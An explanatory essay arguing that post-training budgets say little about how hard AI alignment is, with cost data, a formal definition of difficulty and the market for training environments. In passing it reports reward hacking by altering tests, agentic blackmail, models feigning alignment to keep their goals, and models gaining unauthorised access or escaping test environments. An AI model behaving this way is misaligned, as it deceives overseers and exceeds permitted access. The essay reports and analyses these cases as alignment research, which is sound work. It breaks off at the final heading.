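# Why post-training spending is a poor proxy for the difficulty of alignment

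## What post-training is and what its budget includes

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. It turns the model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Developers also do much of the work of alignment during post-training, which means making an AI system behave as they intend. Companies spend large and growing sums on post-training, and some people take this spending as a sign of how hard alignment is. Whether they are right depends on what a post-training budget pays for and what "hard" means.

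### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens of text (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*).

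This stage produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but only continues text. Lambert gives the example of prompting models with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered that Bush was president, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

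Most post-training uses one or more of three methods. This division is standard in recent research papers. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), for example, tests a new training technique on each method.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. For example, a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish might be paired with a three-line poem, and training raises the probability of that poem's tokens given that request. The method affects whether the model answers, and in what format and tone. If the examples include refusals, it also affects which requests the model turns down. It requires a person or another model that can write the good answers.

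Reinforcement learning from preferences needs only a judge who can pick the better of two answers. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a model might produce one answer about the Apollo program and the collection of surface samples, and another about people who built a special rocket and came home safely. A rater picks the rocket. Many such choices train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer *A* a score *r*(*A*). It puts the chance that a rater prefers *A* to *B* at

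σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model to maximise

expected score − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) stops the model from drifting towards strange text that happens to score well, and β sets how strongly it does so. The method shapes qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness, tact and harmlessness. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback because the raters were originally human, but Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI models.

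In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program grades the answer, so developers do not need the reward model. In the version *DéjàQ* (2026) describes, the score is 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known one or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for distance stays. A typical task would be to write a function that sorts a list of dates, with twenty tests to run it against. The method mainly shapes skill at mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, and Lambert describes an overall shift of computing towards it.

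Lambert calls this kind of reward exact, in contrast to a reward model's learned estimate. It measures exactly whether a model passes the check, but measures less exactly whether the model does what the check was meant to test. A model can pass all twenty tests with a function that only looks up twenty stored answers, or by altering the test file if it has access to it. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. It also happens in preference training, where raters who favour confident or flattering answers teach a model to give them. Training meant to improve a model's coding can therefore leave developers with new misbehaviour to remove.

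The same post-training methods serve both capability and alignment, so a budget reader can't separate spending on the two by method. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a single reinforcement learning stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Supervised fine-tuning also mixes the two, with poems and refusals in the same dataset.

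### What the money buys

Compute is the most visible item. According to Lambert, the full reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 150,000 GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, a plausible rental price for such chips, the run would have cost between $225,000 and $450,000. Scores were still rising when the team had to stop the run, so this estimate does not show how much compute the model could have benefited from.

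The same budget can also include:

- payments to people who write example answers and compare outputs, or the computing that lets AI models do it instead;
- task environments, such as a copy of a software project or a mock online shop, each with a program that grades the result;
- the salaries of researchers and engineers;
- small experiments that settle the recipe before the main run;
- runs that crash, go wrong or produce a model that the company never releases;
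- tests of the model before and after each stage.

Staff alone can be a large expense. According to a breakdown of company accounts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on computing for research and development (R&D) in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else in 2025. The breakdown doesn't separate post-training from other spending. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, but R&D includes pretraining as well as post-training.

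*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates how much of the R&D compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, was used for experiments and how much for final training runs. In the analysis, a final training run is the one that produces the released model.

| Company and period of spending | R&D computing | Share on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
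|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The remainder, more than three quarters in every case, went to uses such as trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released.

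The percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each model needed, the price of chips and how efficiently the chips ran. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training computing. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the research behind Hailuo stays in the total. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion for research in 2024. Still, the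 errors would have to be very large, and all in one direction, for final runs to make up most of the spending at all three companies.

These figures don't separate post-training from pretraining. Denain and Wu count both as part of a final run, and the experiments that make up most of the remainder concern both. The split within final runs is also uncertain. OpenAI made its o-series reasoning models, such as o1, by further training existing models, and Epoch AI used a range of 1% to 30% of the underlying model's training compute to estimate how much compute this took.

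The amount of computation a dollar buys also varies. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at a lower rate in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers. A dollar spent on reinforcement learning therefore buys less computation than a dollar spent on pretraining. Experiments also waste chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

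Which of two models took more computing can depend on whether experiments are counted. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more computing to develop when experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company behind the frontier can skip much of the search by learning the answer from its rivals. Denain and Wu looked at whether such companies spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, since its share is similar to OpenAI's. With three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion.

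### What "difficulty" means

People call alignment easy or hard without saying how they measure difficulty. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that builds on a thread by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, describes a spectrum from "very easy" to "impossible". To ask whether spending tracks a model's place on such a spectrum, we need to define difficulty in terms of effort.

It starts with a standard, which is the highest true rate of serious misbehaviour that the developer or a regulator will accept. The true rate includes cases nobody noticed. For a coding agent, the standard might be that it deletes a user's files without permission in at most one session in a million. The developer or regulator has to set the standard in advance, because otherwise the developer could adopt whatever rate the finished model reached, and every model would pass.

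The required effort is the least effort that would bring a model's true rate of serious misbehaviour down to the standard with the methods available. The difficulty of alignment, for a model of a given capability, is this required effort. In symbols, let *m*(*e*) be the lowest true rate that developers could reach with effort *e*, and let *s* be the standard. Then

difficulty = the smallest *e* for which *m*(*e*) ≤ *s*.

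If no amount of effort is enough, the difficulty is infinite, which corresponds to the "impossible" end of the spectrum. Difficulty in this sense depends on the model, the standard and the methods available. A stricter standard can raise it, and a better method can lower it without any change to the model.

Alignment effort means the resources a developer actually puts into making a model behave as intended, which may be more or less than the effort required. It differs from the post-training budget because that budget also pays for training in coding and mathematics, and because some alignment effort happens outside post-training, for example when developers filter harmful material out of the pretraining data.

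Figures for alignment effort are rare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that AI companies report how they divide their computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D computing between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure is a closer measure of alignment effort than any post-training total, but it covers one week and leaves out staff and data. It also depends on what the company counts as safety work, which is hard to decide when a single training stage teaches both coding and honesty. Westover and Sheffield (2026) had a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when defining which uses of computing advance AI capabilities.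 They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and chose to err on the side of counting too much as capability work.

Difficulty is easy to confuse with the chance that developers will succeed, which also depends on their budgets, competence and haste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's required effort, meaning the minimum needed if the money is well spent, is $50 million. One company spends $80 million on suitable methods and meets the standard. Another spends $20 million on the same model and does not. A third spends $80 million on methods that do not work and also fails. The difficulty is the same for all three.

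The harm a failure would cause is also separate from the difficulty of alignment. A model that drafts greeting cards and an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders could need the same effort to reach the same rate of misbehaviour, though a failure by the hospital agent could kill someone. But when the possible harm is greater, people have reason to demand a stricter standard, which can take more effort to meet.

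## The inference from spending to difficulty

The effort needed to align a model is hard to observe, but parts of post-training budgets are public, so spending can seem like a reasonable proxy for difficulty. Two arguments rely on this proxy. The small-budget argument is that alignment must be easy because developers spend little on it. The growing-budget argument is that alignment must be getting harder because developers spend more on post-training every year.

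Few named authors make either argument in full. Those who publish cost figures mostly draw narrower conclusions, and those who call alignment easy or hard mostly argue from how models behave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article surveying researchers' views, is typical. The optimists it covers point out that models absorb human values from human text and that developers can learn from one model's failures before building the next, but they don't mention what alignment costs. The strongest version of each argument therefore has to be pieced together from claims made for other purposes.

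### Small budgets, so alignment is easy

The best-known figures come from InstructGPT, a set of assistant models that OpenAI made from its text predictor GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the models' outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

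They measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine gets through in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues called the cost of increasing alignment "modest relative to pretraining". They counted data collection and experimental runs but didn't mention salaries. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) put the human feedback at about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year. Yet raters preferred the biggest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

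An optimist can make a good argument from these numbers. If so little work turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, then the model must have learned most of what it needed during pretraining, including what people mean by a helpful answer, and the hard part is already done. *LIMA* (2023) stated a version of this idea as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with users. *LIMA* tested this with only 1,000 prompts and answers, which were enough to make a pretrained model good at following instructions.

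*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis precise by defining the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task using the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The team tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could produce strong performance on some of these tasks.

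Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made a more direct case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike reports that simple interventions work very well. To stop agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own takes harmful steps such as blackmail, Anthropic made some example answers, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. The measured rate fell to about zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and was still about zero when Leike wrote in January 2026.

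The InstructGPT figures measure what was spent on an improvement, which does not show that alignment is easy. OpenAI set no standard in advance, so we cannot tell whether 60 petaflop/s-days was enough to meet one. On tasks where answers should come only from the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT still made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, and did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the models as "far from fully aligned or fully safe". It also said that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, so part of this small budget went towards making the model more capable.

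The InstructGPT team concluded from the low cost that investing more in alignment would be more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks. They did not conclude that alignment was easy, and they added that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. In an August 2022 statement that Leike co-wrote, OpenAI said it did not expect reinforcement learning from human feedback to be sufficient for aligning artificial general intelligence.

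The result about short programs has different limits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" where *LIMA* uses "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety. Their scores are averages over a task, so a model can score very well while deleting a user's files once in every thousand sessions. They also count only the length of the finished program, not the procedure that found it, and a short program can still be hard to find.

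Leike's evidence is better suited to the question because it comes from how the models behave. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI system tries to provoke misconduct in the model and another judges the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect, though the best available, and says that developers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. If alignment is easy for the models Leike describes, the audits are the evidence for it. The amount Anthropic spent adds to that evidence only if the audits show that the spending worked.

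### Growing budgets, so alignment is getting harder

The growing-budget argument starts from figures such as Lambert's estimates, in *The state of post-training in 2025*, of what Meta spent on post-training its Llama models. He put the cost at far below $1 million for the first LLaMA in early 2023, $10–20 million for Llama 2 later that year, and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1 in 2024, when about 200 people worked on it. These are guesses based mainly on headcount and data costs.

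Post-training compute has grown as well. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, when the methods behind reasoning models arrived. By one estimate in the article, compute for this newer kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI did not expect to last much beyond a year.

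Someone who thinks post-training spending has grown because alignment has become harder can argue that post-training competes for money with pretraining and with serving customers, so a company that could get an acceptable product from the InstructGPT recipe would have little reason to pay for more. Newer models can also go wrong in more ways. Besides giving a bad answer, as a chatbot can, an agent with access to a company's servers can delete a database. Reward hacking can add further misbehaviour for the developer to remove.

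Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, comes closest to this position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but argues from the kind and amount of reinforcement learning, not its cost. Hubinger worries about training that rewards outcomes on long tasks, such as running a business for profit. Such training favours models that acquire resources and pursue goals over long periods. A model with long-term goals of its own has a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed, and if it does, rewarding good outcomes no longer corrects them. At the start of 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, the highest of three routes to misaligned goals. In late 2025 it was still Hubinger's main concern, but developers had done too little of such training for the problem to have properly appeared.

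If Hubinger is right, some post-training spending would make alignment harder. The growing-budget argument assumes the reverse, that developers spend more because alignment is hard. A company could double its spending on long business simulations and make its models harder to align without doing any more alignment work. The type of task would also matter more than total spending. In Hubinger's account, the danger comes from tasks that reward gaining influence over the world, and a large budget for short mathematics problems may include no such tasks.

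The growth also has a simpler explanation. Epoch AI reports that, once the new methods existed, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling post-training compute was far cheaper because it was then a small part of the total. A company that wanted only a better coding model would therefore have bought more of it.

Even the rate of growth depends on which costs one counts. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that spending on data labelling grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while the computing cost of training the released models grew 1.3-fold. Inferring difficulty from the first figure would lead to the implausible conclusion that alignment became 88 times harder in a year, but the argument gives no basis for choosing between the two figures.

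### Four premises

To get from a budget to a difficulty, one has to assume four things:

1. A known and stable share of the budget goes to alignment. In practice much of the money pays for capability training.
2. Developers spend about what is required. They may instead spend what competition demands: *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that leading labs took up training from human feedback because they needed it to compete.
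3. The finished model met the standard. Developers can't confirm this if their tests miss some of the failures.
4. Methods and prices hold still. Lambert put a human preference judgement at $5–20 and an AI-generated one at less than a cent, so the same purchase can become hundreds of times cheaper.

A little algebra shows where the first three premises enter. Call the ratio of alignment effort to required effort the coverage. It is 1 if a developer spends exactly what the job needs, and 0.25 if the developer spends a quarter of that. If all the alignment work happens in post-training, then

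required effort = budget × alignment share ÷ coverage.

The budget is only one of the three numbers on the right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's post-training budget rises from 10 units to 100 between two models. Over the same period the share that goes to alignment falls from 50% to 5%, because the company is buying a great deal of training in coding. Its alignment effort was 5 units and is still 5 units. The earlier model needed exactly 5. The later one might need more, the same or less:

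| | Earlier model | Later model, if harder | Later model, if unchanged | Later model, if easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training budget | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alignment effort | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Required effort | 5 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |

The budget rises tenfold in all three cases, so an outsider who sees only the budget can't tell that the required effort has quadrupled in one case and fallen by more than half in another.

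Suppose the company then publishes its alignment shares. The outsider can work out that alignment effort stayed at 5, but all three cases remain possible. Good evidence that the later model met the standard would rule out a required effort of 20, because 5 units would not have been enough. To rule out 2, the outsider would also need to know that the company had not used more effort than required.

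That would leave a required effort of 5, the same as before, but the later model could still be harder to align. It might have needed 20 units with the old methods, and only 5 because researchers had found better ones. Anyone who wants to predict how much effort the next model will require needs to separate changes in the models from changes in the methods, since the methods may not keep improving at the same rate. Price changes cause a similar problem when effort is measured in dollars. If chips become half as expensive, the same spending buys twice as much training.

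The small-budget argument requires fewer premises. The least effort needed to meet a standard can't exceed the effort a developer used to meet it. A small total budget, together with proof that the model met a fixed standard, would therefore show that this model was cheap to align, however the developer divided the money and however much was wasted, provided that the developer did little alignment work outside the budget. The argument then depends almost entirely on that proof, which does not exist for InstructGPT. The conclusion would also extend to more capable models only if the same methods kept working on them.

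The growing-budget argument has no such shortcut. Even when a model meets the standard, its budget gives only an upper bound on the required effort, and that bound can rise while the required effort stays the same. Inferring a tenfold rise in difficulty from a tenfold rise in spending requires all four premises. Even to infer that difficulty rose at all, one needs some reason to think that changes in the alignment share and the coverage did not cancel the rise in spending, as the change in share did in the example.

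### When spending is a usable proxy

Spending on some jobs does track their difficulty fairly well. Drilling household water wells is one example. The driller charges by the metre and stops when the well yields enough water, which a pump test can confirm. Most of the bill is for drilling, and nobody has a reason to go much deeper than necessary. If households in one district all drill in the same year, with similar rigs and at similar prices, a bill twice as large usually means that the water lay deeper or under harder rock.

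The proxy fails if any one of these conditions fails. If a family drills a dry hole to 100 metres and runs out of money, its bill shows only that there is no water within 100 metres of the surface. Comparing a bill from 1960 with one from today would mostly show how drilling rigs and wages have changed.

Research fits this pattern less well. Hubinger uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, the mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The United States spent roughly $25 billion on Apollo, in the dollars of the time, and put people on the Moon within a decade. Work on P versus NP cost a tiny fraction of that, mostly in academics' salaries, and the question stayed open for decades. Ranking the two by spending would make Apollo seem much harder.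 Apollo drew more money because engineers knew which rockets, computers and tests would bring a Moon landing closer, while there was little that funders could buy to bring mathematicians closer to an answer.

Alignment could resemble either case. If researchers know what data and training would bring a model up to the standard, spending may rise with difficulty, as it does with wells. If nobody knows how to attack the remaining problem, no amount of effort with current methods would solve it, and the budget may still be small.

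A usable proxy has to change when the hidden quantity changes, and other influences on it have to be small or known. The relationship also has to hold across the cases being compared, whether those are two companies or two years. Learning that relationship requires measuring the hidden quantity directly at least a few times, as a driller can do by recording depth along with cost. For alignment, there have been almost no such records to help people check what a budget implies about difficulty. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed the research on whether alignment becomes easier or harder as models grow, and found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target changes with a model's capability.

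A proxy can still carry some information without meeting these conditions fully. A rise in spending is evidence that alignment became harder if the rise was more likely in that case than otherwise. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(spending rises | alignment became harder) ÷ P(spending rises | it did not).

Suppose someone thinks spending had a 95% chance of rising if alignment had become harder and an 80% chance if it had not. The ratio is about 1.2, so if they were 50% confident that alignment had become harder, the rise in spending should move them to about 54%. If the second probability were 10%, they should move to about 90%. The growing-budget argument therefore depends heavily on what companies would have spent if alignment had not become harder. If better coding models and competition with rivals would have pushed spending up anyway, the two probabilities are close and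 the rise is weak evidence.

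## How much of the budget goes to capability

The growing-budget argument holds only if a known and stable share of post-training money goes to alignment. Developers rarely publish that share. There is better evidence about how they spent the extra money as budgets grew, and most of it points to capability training, the post-training that makes a model better at tasks such as coding, mathematics or using software.

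### What the extra money bought

In *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert also gave some reasons why post-training became more expensive from one of Meta's Llama models to the next. The first model got only instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning. For Llama 2, Meta added safety training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, with 1.4 million preference pairs. At Lambert's price of $5–20 per judgement, those pairs would have cost $7–28 million and could account for most of Lambert's guess of $10–20 million for Llama 2.

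Preference data comes closer to alignment work than most other items in a post-training budget, because raters can mark down answers that are false, rude or dangerous. Lambert says Llama 3.1 used similar preference data to Llama 2, and attributes the next jump in cost, to more than $50 million, to things like larger models and a post-training team of about 200 people. Lambert also mentions large bills for running models to write, clean and check synthetic training data. If Meta paid about the same for preference data both times, that data's share of the total fell by more than half.

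These figures are an outsider's guesses, and some of the 200 people presumably worked on safety, so we can't use them to calculate the alignment share for either model. But they do give us reason to doubt that the share stayed constant.

Reasoning models also raised post-training's share of compute. Lambert says it can reach 40% or more of the total for models in the style of OpenAI's o1.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. InstructGPT's two post-training runs used about 1.8% of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-3. DeepSeek said that open models did badly on hard tasks, partly because their developers had invested too little compute in post-training, and it credits its larger budget with "unlocking advanced capabilities". Since DeepSeek's stated aim was to improve capability, the more than fivefold difference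 between these ratios doesn't show that alignment became five times harder.

Most of the process DeepSeek describes fits that aim. The company first trained specialist models from one pretrained model, each with large-scale reinforcement learning in a single domain. The domains were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, writing, general question answering, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search ("agentic" means the model works through many steps with tools). None of the domains was honesty or staying within a user's permissions, though the writing and question-answering specialists may have learned some good conduct.

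The specialist models then produced training data for the final model, which nearly matched each specialist in that specialist's domain. A further round of reinforcement learning eliminated the remaining difference. DeepSeek generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for the agentic training.

In that final round, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training into a single stage, because a model trained in several successive stages tends to forget what it learned in the earlier ones. On reasoning and agent tasks, the score depends on a rule-based check of the outcome, the answer's length, and whether the answer keeps to one language. On general tasks, a reward model grades each answer against criteria specific to the prompt.

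An accountant could use the company's logs to divide this stage by type of prompt and calculate how much computing went to general tasks. That amount still wouldn't be the alignment share, because a single prompt may train both capability and alignment. A response to a medical question, for example, might earn points for correct facts and for advising the user to see a doctor, and the model learns from the combined score.

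DeepSeek also made an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose reinforcement learning used only reasoning data and a weaker penalty on length. It performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This reinforcement learning stage was entirely capability training, so its cost does not indicate how difficult alignment is.

A study of chess models shows that the best share of the budget for post-training can rise even when there is no alignment work to do. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in the usual stages. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, using an 81-token vocabulary for recording chess. They then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on puzzles, a model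 scored 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

The team looked for the split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning that solved the most puzzles on the first attempt. When total compute was small, the best split put nearly all of it into pretraining, because starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for a weaker model. As the total grew, additional pretraining helped less, and it became better to shift a larger share to reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

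Reinforcement learning compute grows very fast when a developer's total compute and the best share to devote to reinforcement learning both rise. If the total went from 10 units to 100 and the best share from 5% to 32%, reinforcement learning compute would grow from 0.5 units to 32, a 64-fold increase, even though nothing about alignment had changed.

Chess puzzles are a narrow domain, so the same percentages are unlikely to hold for commercial models. The result also depends on the measure of success. When Shen and colleagues allowed 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, reinforcement learning helped less, and additional pretraining was often the better use of compute. They found part of the pattern outside chess too, where a language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, improved faster under reinforcement learning after longer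 pretraining.

### The market for practice tasks

AI developers now buy many tasks for reinforcement learning. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell reinforcement learning environments, such as copies of a spreadsheet program or of a holiday-rental website. A task adds an instruction and a grader to an environment. In the spreadsheet program, the model might have to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one.

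| Item | Price that Barber and Denain give |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive. The computing needed to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task. At that rate, a developer who bought 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each would pay $10 million for the tasks and $24 million for the computing.

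The market began with mathematics and coding. Coding remains a major source of demand, and demand is growing quickly for office tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. Interviewees also expected longer tasks that require an agent to use several programs. One employee of a supplier said requests for training environments were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmark environments.

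In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That sum is 20 times the minimum that Lambert guessed for all of Llama 3.1's post-training, and most of it would go to capability if it followed the rest of the market. Barber and Denain note that people in the industry tend to separate these environments from reinforcement learning from human feedback and from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. Different companies and teams often work on them. Still, a developer could order an environment that rewards an agent for asking permission before it deletes anything, and the invoice might look the same as one for a coding task.

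This market is also likely to become more expensive as models improve. The training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start. Once it succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task and move on to harder ones. Replacing those tasks can mean paying experts for more complicated work.

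### Work that serves both purposes

The evidence so far suggests that much of the new money went to capability training. Estimating the share spent on alignment would also require dividing up the cost of work that serves both capability and alignment.

Protection against reward hacking is the clearest case. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called it the most important mark of quality in an environment. A model with a coding task may search for a published solution. If the designers set up the project carelessly, the model may also find later versions of the code in which the bug is already fixed. One founder said that checking an environment for such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

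A company would pay for checks that stop a model from fooling its grader whether it cared only about capability or only about alignment. A grader that can be fooled wastes computing and teaches the wrong skill, and rewarding a model for cheating may teach it to cheat elsewhere. Accountants have a similar problem with joint costs. A sheep farmer can only divide the cost of feed between wool and mutton arbitrarily, and would save none of it by giving up wool. Splitting the cost of a secure grader equally between capability and alignment would be just as arbitrary.

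Training a model to follow instructions also improves both capability and alignment. A coding agent that follows a user's request not to touch the payment system is more useful and less likely to do damage. DeepSeek treats weak instruction-following as one of the shortcomings that hold back open models as agents, so its training to fix this would count as capability, even though much the same improvement counted as alignment in an assistant like InstructGPT.

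Training can also create alignment problems, which makes it harder to divide spending between capability and alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed several incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in three of the incidents they reached the internet only because of a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic blamed operational security failures, but also named two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

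One plausible source of that willingness is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for finishing a task no matter how it does so. The incidents alone can't establish this, since the models could have picked up the tendency in other ways. If this explanation is right, a developer may pay for the alignment work that capability training creates later and under a different budget heading.

In a hypothetical case, a developer saves $1 million by buying environments with weak graders, then spends $2 million training away the cheating that the model learned from them. A careful competitor buys better environments and has no such cheating to train away. The careless developer's accounts show more alignment spending, and a higher alignment share, because it bought worse training material. Someone who took those accounts at face value could conclude that the developer had taken alignment more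 seriously, or that its model was harder to align to begin with.

### Safety work outside post-training

Some safety work never enters a post-training budget. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If that work made up 30% of a company's computing costs, the total would rise by 6%. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring.

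OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced this. Two events had prompted the changes. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

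An outsider who watched only the reinforcement learning budget would have seen less activity during those two weeks, just as the company was putting more work into safety. Monitoring creates a different problem for the proxy because it may block an agent's harmful actions without making the agent less likely to attempt them. A developer that can monitor cheaply may therefore do less alignment training and still meet the same standard for harm. Whether this makes alignment easier depends on whether the standard counts the attempts that the monitor blocked.

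### Anthropic's 6%

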